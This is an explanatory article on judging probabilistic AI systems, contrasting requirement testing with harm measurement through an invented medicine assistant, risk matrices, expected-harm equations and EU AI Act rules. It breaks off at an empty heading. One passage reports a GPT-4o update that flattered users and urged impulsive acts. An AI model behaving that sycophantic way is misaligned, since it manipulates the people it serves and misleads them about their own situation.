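# Measuring the harm done by probabilistic AI systems and testing them against requirements

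## Meeting requirements and avoiding harm are different questions

Many AI systems are probabilistic, meaning that they can respond differently to the same request. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the best-known example. Developers, buyers and regulators can judge whether such a system is fit for use in two ways. They can write down in advance what it must do and test it against those requirements, or they can estimate the harm that will result from its use and measure that harm after release.

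Whether a system meets its requirements and whether it does harm are separate judgements, but they are easy to confuse because they often agree. For example, a hypothetical assistant answers the public's questions about medicines, and its maker requires it to give the dose and warnings printed in the official leaflet. It could do harm or avoid it whether or not it meets that requirement.

| | No harm follows | Harm follows |
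|---|---|---|
| **Requirement met** | The dose and warnings are correct, and the reader takes the medicine safely. | The dose and warnings are correct. Reassured, the reader treats a serious infection at home and sees a doctor too late. |
| **Requirement not met** | The assistant leaves out a warning about alcohol. The reader does not drink. | The assistant gives ten times the leaflet's dose, and the reader takes it. |

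An assessor who looks only at requirements will pass the assistant that reassured the infected reader. The assistant that drops warnings will pass an assessment of harm alone until a missing warning leads to harm. Real systems have also broken rules and, by luck, injured no one, as Waymo's driverless cars did when they illegally passed stopped school buses.

A requirement is a statement, fixed before testing, of what a system or its maker must do. Compliance is meeting the stated requirements, whatever the consequences. A failure is an event in which the system does not meet a requirement, so the missing alcohol warning is a failure whether or not the reader drinks. Harm is damage to people, property, rights or the environment. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. A hazard can exist without any failure. For example,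 misplaced reassurance is a hazard of the medicine assistant even when every word of its answer is correct. Engineers look for hazards through hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways harm could arise.

### Harm from a system that does what its makers intended

Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) argues that AI developers have confused safety with meeting requirements. In engineering, a system requirement expresses functions that satisfy the intent or needs of stakeholders, while safety means preventing the system from harming its surroundings. In AI research, however, "safety" often refers to value alignment, the effort to make a system's goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf classes alignment as one kind of requirement, because requirements express intentions and values. She argues that developers who equate alignment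 with safety have avoided asking what damage a system could do to others while behaving just as the developers intended.

Khlaaf's example is a self-driving car that is required to get into the correct lane before a turn. A car that swerves in front of a cyclist to get there still meets this requirement. She therefore pairs it with a safety requirement that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force any other road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Braking at that rate reduces speed by about 7 kilometres per hour each second.

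The braking rule is also a requirement once somebody writes it down, but it comes from a different source than the lane rule. The lane rule follows from what the passenger wants, while the braking rule follows from asking who else is on the road and how they could get hurt. Considering the passenger's wishes, however carefully, would not produce it. A car can also meet the written rule and still cause harm, because a safety requirement contains a prediction about which behaviour leads to harm, and that prediction can be wrong. The braking rule covers road users at legal speeds, so a car that cuts across a speeding motorcyclist complies with it. The rule would also miss a nervous cyclist who falls without braking hard.

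In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, the software-safety engineer Nancy Leveson wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". This sweeping claim fits conventional software best, since a conventional program usually follows its instructions exactly. Probabilistic systems also present a further difficulty, because they may not reliably meet even a good requirement.

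### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and a procedure known as decoding then picks one token. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-service system has four possible next moves: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. The scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probability of move *i* is

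$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the move's score and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the procedure favours high scores. At a temperature of 1, the system looks up the order 63.7% of the time and denies the request 1.9% of the time. At 0.5, denials fall to about 0.1%. At 2, they rise to 7.9%. The customer's message and the model are the same throughout. Each choice also feeds into the next one, so a small difference early on can send the system down another path altogether.

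A model's answers to the same request can vary even at temperature zero, where the procedure always takes the top-scoring token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one model, given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

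The cause is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number handled at once, which depends on how busy the server is, can change that order. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can alter which one ranks higher. The researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that the number of requests no longer affected the result, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten arithmetic was slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better of their two versions. Identical answers can still be wrong, as when an assistant gives the same wrong dose 1,000 times.

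Other variation comes from outside the model. People use a configured system, which is a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting of use. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random draws cannot keep a web page or a database from changing. The people around the system change too. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) describes programs that predict sepsis, a dangerous and hard-to-diagnose condition, in intensive-care patients. The programs were praised at first, but some became less useful in the same hospital over time, perhaps because staff turned over and doctors behaved differently. Some that worked in one hospital did less well in another.

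Makers also replace the model itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) says that cloud providers may change a model without announcing it or changing its name. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, warns that such changes look like noise in data from a single moment but are systematic, and that an assessor has to test for them.

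A single test score mixes together chance in the answers and chance in the questions. If an assessor asks one question many times, the answers vary. If the assessor asks many questions once each, the score also depends on which questions happened to come up. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with a standard identity, the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

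Here $A$ is the mark for an answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong), $x$ is the question and $\epsilon$ is the random draw behind the answer. $\mathrm{Var}_x[\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A]]$ is the variance of the average mark from question to question. $\mathrm{E}_x[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]]$ is the variance of marks for answers to the same question, averaged over questions.

Suppose a system is right half the time, so the variance in correctness is 0.25. If it always gets the same half of the questions right and the rest wrong, all of that variance comes from differences between questions. If instead it gets each question right on half its attempts, the variance comes entirely from chance in answering. Both systems get the same score, but their errors affect users very differently. A medicine assistant with consistent errors might mislead everyone who asks about a particular drug, while one with scattered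 errors would occasionally mislead people asking about any drug.

Repeating the questions and averaging the marks reduces the effect of chance in the answers, but not in the choice of questions. Wang gives the example of two models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions and get 50 and 52 right. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, a new set of 100 questions would typically shift a score by about 5, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that one model is better.

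This reasoning assumes that the test questions and the real ones come from the same population. Kroll and Berzins imagine engineers testing a targeting system on land in a temperate zone, and the military then using it near deserts, where dust clouds are common. If none of the tests included dust, repeating them any number of times won't show how well the system works in it.

### What a specification can still fix

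A tester of conventional software supplies an input and compares the output with the expected one. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, explain why this does not work for agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Correctness becomes "distributional rather than point-valued". Several different answers may be equally acceptable, and a test can pass on one run and fail on the next even though the system has not changed. Programmers can often fix a wrong output in ordinary software by correcting the code that produced it, but Kroll and Berzins hold that probabilistic systems do not allow such case-by-case fixes, and that assessors have to judge them by how often they are right.

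A specification for an AI system can still set limits on behaviour. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must never delete a file before backing it up. The agent can still choose its wording and the steps it takes. Ordinary software around the model can sometimes enforce the limit by refusing the deletion, so that compliance no longer depends on the model's output. When nobody knows the right answer in advance, a specification can instead require a particular relation between answers. Checking for such a relation is called metamorphic testing, which *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) recommends for software built on language models. For instance, the medicine assistant should give the same dose when a user rephrases the question.

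A specification can also set acceptable error rates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests running a task 10 to 50 times and requiring a minimum share of successes, with the minimum at 100% for safety-critical tasks. Even the 100% minimum is a weak test, because a system that fails once in a thousand runs will get through 50 runs without a failure about 95% of the time. An average can also hide a group for which the system always fails. Kroll and Berzins describe a program that identifies aircraft parts, most of them from fixed-wing aircraft, and could score well while getting every helicopter part wrong. The remedy is to set and check a rate for each group that matters, which requires someone who knows the field well enough to identify them.

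Finally, a specification can require a company to keep records, retest after every update and have a way to withdraw a bad release. Makers of safety-critical software have long had to follow rules about how they develop it, because software fails through design mistakes, whereas hardware parts also break down at random, at rates engineers can measure. Khlaaf doubts that such rules will do as much for machine learning, since a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. She is also sceptical of failure rates, because measuring failures as if they were random does little to uncover the design flaw behind them. Her position and that of Kroll and Berzins serve different needs, though they appear to contradict each other. A buyer needs to know how often a system fails in a given setting, while an engineer who has to fix it needs to know why it fails.

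### The case for each approach

The great advantage of requirements is that they can be applied before anyone gets hurt. A maker can build to them, and a regulator can reject a system that breaks them. When the possible harm is grave enough, it would be irresponsible to wait and measure it. Checking takes little effort, at least where a computer can mark the answers, and the maker can repeat the checks after each update. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) treats automated checks of this kind as a gate that a new version has to pass before release. Requirements are also easier to enforce. An inspector can show from the transcript alone that the medicine assistant left out a warning, but to show that the omission injured someone, a court needs the patient's history and some evidence of what the patient would have done if warned.

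Requirements help only if somebody thinks of them and tests for them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. The update had generally done well on automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, but none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the tests and user reactions were favourable. After monitoring the rollout for two days, OpenAI changed its mind and began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time and concedes that desirable qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects", a point close to Khlaaf's.

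The Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so the update broke a requirement, though one that nobody had turned into a release test. The episode is therefore not a clear case of a system meeting its requirements and still doing harm. The trial with users is not straightforward evidence for measuring outcomes either, because the outcome it measured was whether people liked the answers, and people can like flattery. The company had no measure of whether users were better or worse off, and its account of the episode gives no count of people harmed.

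Measuring the right outcome, though, can reveal problems that no specification anticipated. An assessor who counts poisonings will count them whatever the cause, including how people treat the system. Kroll and Berzins cite studies in which people rated advice from machines as worse than advice from humans, regardless of its quality, but followed it more often. Testing the advice alone would not reveal this behavior. Counting harm also keeps attention on what people care about. Patients want to avoid being poisoned, and few of them mind whether every warning in a leaflet appeared on the screen. If a requirement prevents no harm, whoever set it can drop it and spend the effort elsewhere.

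Harm can be measured this way only after it has happened and somebody has noticed it and traced it to the system. When the harm is rare, a clean record is weak evidence of safety. A year without a reported poisoning may mean that the medicine assistant's missing alcohol warnings do not matter, or only that the readers who needed them did not drink alcohol. Kroll and Berzins also warn that operators who stray slightly outside safe conditions without an accident come to regard straying as acceptable. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, therefore needs more evidence than an absence of accidents.

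## Deciding what to measure

Before anyone can test the claim that a medicine assistant is safe, someone must specify which events would count against it, and how many of them, out of how many occasions, would be too many. To reach a measurable claim, assessors can either start from a written requirement and make it precise enough for a tester to count failures, or start from the people the system could hurt and work back to what the system does.

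The two routes can lead to very different assessments of the same system. As an invented example, suppose the assistant answers 2,000,000 questions a year, each from a different person, and 100,000 of the questions are about doses. The body responsible for the assistant will accept at most 10 added injuries a year, meaning injuries beyond the baseline (the harm that would have occurred without the assistant).

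### Making a requirement precise

The maker wants the assistant to give the dose stated in the official leaflet. An assessor has to make five choices to test this.

| Choice | For the medicine assistant |
|---|---|
| **Event:** what counts as a failure | The answer gives a dose above the maximum on the medicine's label |
| **Exposure unit:** what to count failures out of | One answer to a question about a dose |
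| **Population:** which cases the claim covers | The 100,000 dose questions that the public asks in a year |
| **Tolerance:** the highest acceptable rate | 1 answer in 1,000 |
| **Confidence:** how sure the assessor must be | 95% |

Exposure is the number of occasions on which harm could occur, and the exposure unit defines what counts as one occasion. Before testing, the responsible body sets the tolerance, which is the highest rate of failure or harm it will accept. The requirement's tolerance of 1 in 1,000 allows 100 excessive doses among a year's 100,000 dose answers. The assessor needs a confidence level because a test covers only a sample of answers, and a lucky sample can make a poor system look good. The assessor uses the results to calculate an upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate consistent with the data at 95% confidence. The assistant passes if that bound is no higher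 than 1 in 1,000.

These choices also determine whom the requirement protects. The event covers only doses above the maximum, so an answer that tells a person with epilepsy to take too little medicine does not count as a failure, even though it could cause a seizure. The population matters too. Suppose that 5,000 of the dose questions concern children and that all 100 excessive doses occur among them. The assistant still complies because its overall rate is 1 in 1,000, but it gives an excessive dose in 1 in 50 answers about children. The requirement therefore needs a separate rate and tolerance for children.

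The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires this kind of precision. The law's text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. High-risk systems are those that the Act allows on the market only if they meet mandatory requirements. The thresholds have to be set before testing because a maker who had seen the results could always choose a threshold that the system passes. The article gives no figures for the thresholds and leaves others to set them.

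### How the choice of event changes the probability

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm will occur and the severity of that harm (European Commission, *Article 3*). *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that the probability has no single value until someone specifies the event. It gives the example of a weather forecast, where a 40% chance of rain may mean that it rained on 40% of similar days in the past, that rain will fall for about 40% of the day (in which case some rain is almost certain), or that rain will fall on about 40% of the area.

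The medicine assistant has the same ambiguity. Suppose that 2% of excessive doses injure someone, so that the 100 excessive doses in a year cause 2 injuries. An assessor could describe those 2 injuries with any of these probabilities:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A question of any kind leads to an injury from an excessive dose | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A dose answer leads to such an injury | 1 in 50,000 |
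| An excessive dose, once given, leads to an injury | 1 in 50 |
| At least one such injury happens during the year | About 86% |

The last figure assumes that the injuries occur independently. All four figures describe the same harm from the same assistant, but if its maker advertised the first and a critic quoted the last, they would seem to disagree about the facts.

Gasiola and colleagues are particularly concerned about small harms that accumulate. A single social-media post may affect a reader's mental health only slightly, and harmful posts may be rare among the many the reader sees. The risk looks low if the event being measured is one interaction, but it may be high if the event is what happens to that reader over a year.

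Providers, the companies that supply AI systems, and deployers, the companies that use them, can exploit this freedom by choosing the interpretation that suits them. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". The Act gives companies a reason to do it, because it presumes that certain sensitive uses are high-risk but exempts a system if the company judges that it poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues describe the danger but don't document a company that has done this. They add that neither the Act's impact assessment nor the Commission's later guidelines offer a method for calculating risk, so the company also chooses how to calculate it.

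Gasiola and colleagues describe collecting little data as one form of risk hacking. A frequentist, who identifies probability with how often something happens, might assign a probability of zero to a harm that has not yet appeared, so a company that collects little data will observe little harm. This concern applies when an assessor reports only the observed rate, but not when the assessor reports an upper confidence bound, because less data makes the bound higher and a company that wants a low figure has to test more. Gasiola and colleagues mention such bounds as a deliberately cautious choice, but their main recommendation is to require estimates under several interpretations of probability. For the assistant, that would mean publishing the whole table, along with the count of 2 injuries a year from which it is derived.

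The count still needs a denominator that fits the claim. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for evaluating AI systems, which nobody has yet validated in practice. It separates several quantities that companies often treat as one, including everything an activity puts at risk, the decisions the system influenced, the decisions a failure affected, and the decisions followed by harm. Many readers do nothing with the assistant's answers, so its 2,000,000 questions overstate the number of decisions it influenced. Dividing injuries by all the questions therefore makes the assistant look safer than it is for the people who rely on it.

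### Starting from the people who could get hurt

An assessor who starts from harm must first describe who will use the system and where. Engineers of self-driving cars call this description an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city roads or in a storm. Khlaaf extends the idea to AI in general, because models that can do almost anything have too many possible uses for anyone to assess all their risks at once. She points out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no approval for vehicles in general. She concludes that a general-purpose model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

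Khlaaf's description has five headings: the field of application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, characteristics that discrimination law protects (such as age, disability or race), and assets such as data and equipment. The people involved include users, the people whose data trained the model, the workers who label data, and the humans a company places "in the loop" to check decisions. She insists on specifying what those humans are there to do, since companies sometimes cite their presence as a reason to skip other precautions.

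For the medicine assistant, the description might read "members of the public in one country, asking by phone about medicines that pharmacies sell, for themselves or for a child, with no pharmacist checking the answer". If the maker wrote "healthy adults" instead, the analysis would be easier, but people with kidney disease would still ask. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) warns that an assessor who needs a manageable safety case may choose a context narrower than the one in which people will use the system, and so leave some risks out of the analysis. If the maker does not enforce the domain, for example by having the assistant decline questions outside it, the description only records how the maker hoped people would use the assistant.

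After settling the conditions of use, the assessor lists hazards. Khlaaf's worksheet gives each hazard a row, with columns for its source, the event that triggers it, the five headings and the possible effects. One row covers a program that classifies skin cancers and learned from too few images of darker skin. The trigger is its use on a patient who is not white, and the effect is a higher chance of missing a cancer. Another row covers a software fault in a self-driving car, in which a calculation returns a value that is not a number, that value carries through to the speed limit setting, and the car accelerates out of control. A third row covers the lasting distress that workers may suffer from labelling hateful material to train a model, a harm that testing the finished model would never reveal.

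A short version for the assistant needs only three columns.

| Hazard | How it could injure someone | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives too high a dose | The reader trusts the answer over the packet and takes it | Excessive doses, and injuries among people who received one |
| A correct answer reassures someone who is seriously ill | The reader treats the illness at home and sees a doctor too late | People who put off care because of an answer and came to harm |
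| The assistant helps someone who wants to abuse a medicine | The person follows the answer | Attempts that get past the safeguards, and injuries that follow |

The dose requirement addresses only the hazard in the top row. If correct answers lead 1 questioner in 20,000 to delay care and suffer an injury as a result, 2,000,000 questioners would suffer 100 such injuries a year, fifty times as many as the excessive doses cause.

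### Rating hazards by severity and likelihood

Assessors need to prioritize long lists of hazards. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a military standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, gives one widely known method. For each hazard, an assessor places the possible mishap (an unintended harmful event) in one of four severity categories, from Catastrophic, which includes any death, down to Negligible, which includes injuries that cause no lost workdays. The assessor then chooses a probability level, from Frequent to Improbable, with a further level for hazards that designers have eliminated. A grid assigns each combination of severity and probability a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low.

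An appendix to the standard gives example figures for the levels. Frequent means a probability of at least 1 in 10, and Improbable means less than 1 in 1,000,000. The appendix defines frequency as the number of mishaps during a specified exposure, such as flight hours, missile firings or miles driven. For the medicine assistant, the rating depends on which exposure is chosen. If an excessive dose typically makes the injured person miss a few days' work, the standard classes the injury as Marginal, the third category. The probability of such an injury is 1 in 1,000,000 per question, which is Remote, and the grid gives a Medium risk. Over a year the probability is 86%, which is Frequent, and the grid gives a Serious risk for the same injuries.

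The levels are also wide. Remote runs from 1 in 1,000,000 to just under 1 in 1,000, so it includes both the excessive doses and the delayed care, at 1 in 20,000. If the injuries are equally severe, the grid gives the two hazards the same rating although one injures fifty times as many people. The names of the levels also vary in meaning between documents. "Occasional" in the standard's example means between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, while Khlaaf, in rating the hazard of a biased language model, uses it for anything up to 1 in 10. The standard requires each programme to record its numerical definitions, and gives preference to representative data on frequency over verbal descriptions where such data exist. A grid of this kind is good for deciding which hazards to examine first, but it cannot show whether the assistant stays within 10 injuries a year.

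Its definitions also reflect its military origin. It defines a mishap as unintentional death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment, which leaves out discrimination. Khlaaf therefore uses an adapted scale from earlier work on code-writing models. On this scale, manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may lead to mental or physical harm counts as Critical, the second-highest category.

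The standard also ranks remedies. The best is a design change that removes the hazard, followed in order by design changes that make a mishap less likely or less severe, engineered features that interrupt it, and devices that warn of danger. Labels, instructions and training come last, and the standard advises against relying on them alone where a mishap could be Critical or Catastrophic. The assistant's maker could remove most of the dose hazard by having ordinary software display the leaflet's own text whenever someone asks about a dose. A check that blocks any dose above the labelled maximum would be an engineered feature. Small print advising readers to consult a doctor would rank last. In Khlaaf's framework, such remedies become safety requirements, and the assessor rates each hazard again once they are in place.

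### Tracing the steps to an injury

Ratings give little information about how a hazard leads to an injury. Probabilistic risk assessment, which gained prominence in the Apollo space programme, breaks that process into steps. In a nuclear power station, engineers identify the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and estimate the probability of each. They can then add protection at the step where it would help most. The method suits industries where disasters are too rare to count, because engineers often have data on the separate steps, such as how frequently a valve sticks, even if the full sequence has never occurred.

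That advantage shrinks when the system is an AI model. Wisakanto and colleagues observe that engineers can mathematically combine the known failure rates of a power grid's generators, transformers and breakers, but a neural network does not divide into parts in this way. It may also fail in ways its designers never imagined, and tests reveal only some of them.

Their adaptation of the method therefore requires less precision. Assessors estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, for instance by order of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. To find hazards, they systematically review the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the areas of life it could affect. They trace pathways from the system's features to possible harms, and from harms back to features. For example, an assessor would ask whom the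 medicine assistant's fluent and confident style might mislead, and which of the assistant's features could have contributed to a late diagnosis.

Bands of this kind would at least separate 2 injuries a year from 100. The estimates may still be little more than organised opinion where nobody has relevant data. Writing down the assumptions does not make them true, but it lets other people find the weak ones. Wisakanto and colleagues also point to risks that people understand in principle but current tests miss. The assistant's false reassurance could easily be one of these, since any doctor could have described it but no test of doses would detect it.

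### Expected harm

The steps from failure to injury can be written as a multiplication. Srivastava and Sah's *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) makes this its central equation. In simplified form it is

$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{failure}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{failure}) \times \text{severity}$$

where $P(\text{harm} \mid \text{failure})$ is the probability that harm follows once a failure has occurred, and severity is the average size of the harm when it does. For one of the assistant's dose answers, counting each injury as 1, the calculation is

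$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{2}{100} \times 1 = \frac{1}{50{,}000}$$

Over 100,000 dose answers this comes to 2 injuries a year.

Each factor calls for different evidence and a different remedy. Testing the assistant's answers can estimate the error rate. The share of errors that cause injury also depends on what happens after a wrong answer. A reader has to believe it, ignore the packet and take the dose, and some who do so will come to no harm. If the maker let the assistant order medicines and program an automatic dispenser, that share could rise sharply while the error rate stayed the same. The severity of an injury depends on the medicine and the patient.

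The equation holds under an assumption that Srivastava and Sah state openly, which is that harm occurs only after a failure. For the medicine assistant this is badly wrong. The equation finds the 2 injuries from excessive doses and misses the 100 from correct answers. Srivastava's later proposal, R-BED, drops the assumption and keeps three pathways to harm apart:

| Pathway | Expected harm per occasion | In the example |
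|---|---|---|
| Failure | P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × severity | 2 injuries a year |
| Correct behaviour | P(harm from behaviour that meets every requirement) × severity | 100 injuries a year |
| Misuse | P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt and the safeguards) × severity | No figure |

Only the first row contains a failure rate, so better dose answers or a stricter dose requirement can save at most 2 people a year. Finding harm from correct behaviour requires following people who received correct answers, which testers have little reason to do. Srivastava treats misuse separately because the number of attempts is not stable. People try more often when they hear that an attack works and may give up when it fails, so an estimate holds only for the version and amount of effort tested. Any figure for misuse of an invented assistant would be a guess.

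Adding the pathways can count an injury twice, since one injury can have two causes. For example, a reader might take too much of a painkiller and also put off seeing a doctor. Srivastava gives limits for the total when the overlap is unknown. The total is at least as large as the largest pathway and no larger than the sum, so the assistant's total lies between 100 and 102 injuries a year.

### When an average is not enough

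The expected number of injuries can be low even when a disaster is possible. Suppose that an update makes the assistant give ten times the correct dose of a common painkiller, that a tenth of dose questions concern this medicine, and that nobody notices for a week. About 190 people would receive the wrong dose. At the usual 2%, roughly 4 would be injured, twice the number expected from excessive doses in a whole year, and a tenfold error might well injure a larger share. R-BED calls for at least one such scenario for every hazard with severe or irreversible consequences. The scenario does not need a probability. It is meant to show whether the system and the organisation could cope, and the maker must still examine it when the average harm is low.

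Gasiola and colleagues identify a related problem for regulators, who could rate an extremely severe but very improbable harm as minimal risk if they simply multiplied probability by severity. They argue that the Act puts severity first. With some exceptions, it bans the police from identifying people in public places in real time by their faces or other bodily features, regardless of how probable harm is. Similarly, in MIL-STD-882E's grid, a hazard that could kill rates at least Medium until designers eliminate it.

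A severity-first assessor sets aside the minor harms and estimates probabilities only for the rest. This saves effort, since probabilities take a lot of work to estimate, but it discards minor harms however common they are, whereas starting with probability would discard rare catastrophes. That is a problem for the severity-first approach of Gasiola and colleagues, whose own example is social-media posts that each do very little damage. An assessor can avoid the problem by rating the severity of a year's posts together instead of a single post, but must then decide again what counts as one event.

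### Who should set the tolerance

By the figures so far, the medicine assistant meets its dose requirement but injures about 100 people a year, and the tolerance is 10 added injuries. It may also prevent injuries, so finding the number it adds requires a comparison with the baseline. If it prevented none, then to stay within the tolerance without changing the dose answers, the maker would have to cut the injuries from delayed care from 100 to 8, or 1 questioner in 250,000.

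Somebody has to choose the tolerance of 10 injuries a year, because it can't be derived mathematically. Whether they state it as a total or a rate also matters. Ten injuries a year among 2,000,000 questions is 1 injury per 200,000 questions. If the assistant received ten times as many questions, a tolerance of 1 in 200,000 would allow 100 injuries a year, while a tolerance of 10 a year would require the rate to fall to 1 in 2,000,000. A patient deciding whether to ask one question will care about the rate, while a health service that has to treat the injured will care about the total.

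Older fields have had time to settle such figures. Wisakanto and colleagues cite aviation requirements that keep the probability of a catastrophic failure below 1 in a billion per flight hour. Khlaaf thinks tolerances are hard to set for machine learning because the models operate at great scale and fail in new and unpredictable ways that nobody can yet quantify as engineers do for control equipment. This is a reason to distrust an estimate of harm, but people can still decide how much harm would be too much. A health authority could set a limit of 10 injuries a year without knowing how the assistant works.

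The maker is poorly placed to decide alone how much risk is acceptable, since it earns the revenue while other people suffer the injuries. Yet the AI Act more or less leaves the decision to the maker. Article 9 requires that the risk remaining from each hazard, and from the system overall, be judged acceptable, and Gasiola and colleagues read the Act as leaving it to providers and deployers to assess that risk and keep it at an acceptable level. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2024), Fraser and Bello y Villarino called the approach in the Commission's original draft unworkable. They supported amendments that would make the judgement take account of reasonableness and weigh costs against benefits, with more guidance from regulators and more involvement of the people affected.

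The US military has a more definite procedure, set out in MIL-STD-882E. An official with the appropriate authority must accept the known risks before anyone is exposed to them. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the users must also formally agree. That representative comes from the command responsible for the people exposed and has the same rank as the official. If later mishap reports show that a risk is greater than people thought, the Department of Defense requires the risk to be formally accepted again.

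No one person can speak for the public that uses a medicine assistant, so a health regulator could set the tolerance after hearing from patients, doctors and the maker, and could publish its reasons. The maker would estimate what each level of safety would cost and what benefits the public would lose if the assistant were withdrawn. These estimates need scrutiny, because a maker can inflate the cost of safety as easily as it can understate a risk. Whoever sets the tolerance should also say whether it covers all users together or each vulnerable group separately, since 10 injuries spread across the population and 10 injuries to children may not be equally acceptable.

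### Harms that resist a number

The AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, including privacy, freedom of expression and freedom from discrimination. Suppose the medicine assistant's operator lets an advertiser see that a named woman asked about medicines to avoid in pregnancy. She suffers no physical injury and may never learn of the disclosure. Gasiola and colleagues give several reasons why the severity of such harm is hard to measure. The harm may be only a loss of control or a fear of future misuse, with no visible trace. Its severity also depends on whether one considers the person affected, a group or society. A system with millions of users may affect so many later events that nobody can follow them all.

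Money is the usual common unit, and courts sometimes put a price on a right. In one case that Gasiola and colleagues cite, an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the Union. That doesn't mean 1,000 such transfers do €400,000 of harm, or that a company may make them if it earns more than that from them. When preparing the Act, the Commission said that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in money.

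Assessors can still rank harms. Gasiola and colleagues recommend ordinal scales, which rank one interference with a right as worse than another without measuring by how much. Courts already make such comparisons when deciding which of two rights should prevail. For the medicine assistant, a scale might begin with an employee of the maker reading a question without good reason. An advertiser learning who asked it would be worse, and an employer learning of the woman's pregnancy worse still. An assessor should not number these levels 1, 2 and 3 and average them, because nothing shows that two incidents at the lowest level equal one at the next. Srivastava suggests estimating the probability that harm reaches a stated level or worse. The responsible body can then set a tolerance for each level, such as no more than one disclosure to an advertiser in a million questions.

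Leaving rights out of the calculation has the same effect as counting every violation of them as zero, although the ranking will be open to dispute and an assessor who reports only the injuries will appear more rigorous. For some harms, the responsible body may refuse to accept any rate. It would then prohibit them, for example by requiring that the assistant's operator never pass a named person's questions to an employer, and testers could check the prohibition like any other requirement.

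## Testing a requirement when the answers vary

The medicine assistant may give a dose above the labelled maximum in at most 1 answer in 1,000, and an assessor has to be 95% confident that it keeps to this limit. Dobriban (2025) points out in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* that generative AI comes by default with no guarantee of correctness or safety, and studying the model's design won't show whether the assistant meets the limit. The assessor therefore has to run the system, count its failures and infer how often it would fail on untested questions. Manufacturers judge a batch of goods from a sample in much the same way, and engineers call the procedure an acceptance test.

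For the assistant, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the tolerance, the confidence level, the number of trials and the number of failures the system may have and still pass.
2. Freeze the configured system, so that nothing in it changes between trials.
3. Draw dose questions at random from those the public will ask.
4. Put each question to the system as a user would, and keep the answer.
5. Grade every answer by a written rule.
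6. Calculate the upper confidence bound on the failure rate.
7. Pass the system only if the bound is no higher than the tolerance.

If the assistant recommends two tablets up to four times a day, the grader must know the tablets' strength to tell whether the dose is excessive. The assessor must correct the count of excessive doses for any grading mistakes. The grading rule must also cover answers that contain no dose. An assistant that refused every question would never give an excessive dose and would pass, so the maker needs a separate requirement for how often it must answer.

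The assessor has to fix the number of trials beforehand because otherwise a maker could keep testing until the results looked good. A system that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. A maker who ran 14 separate tests of that system and reported only the best would have a better than even chance of showing a pass.

### What a clean test shows

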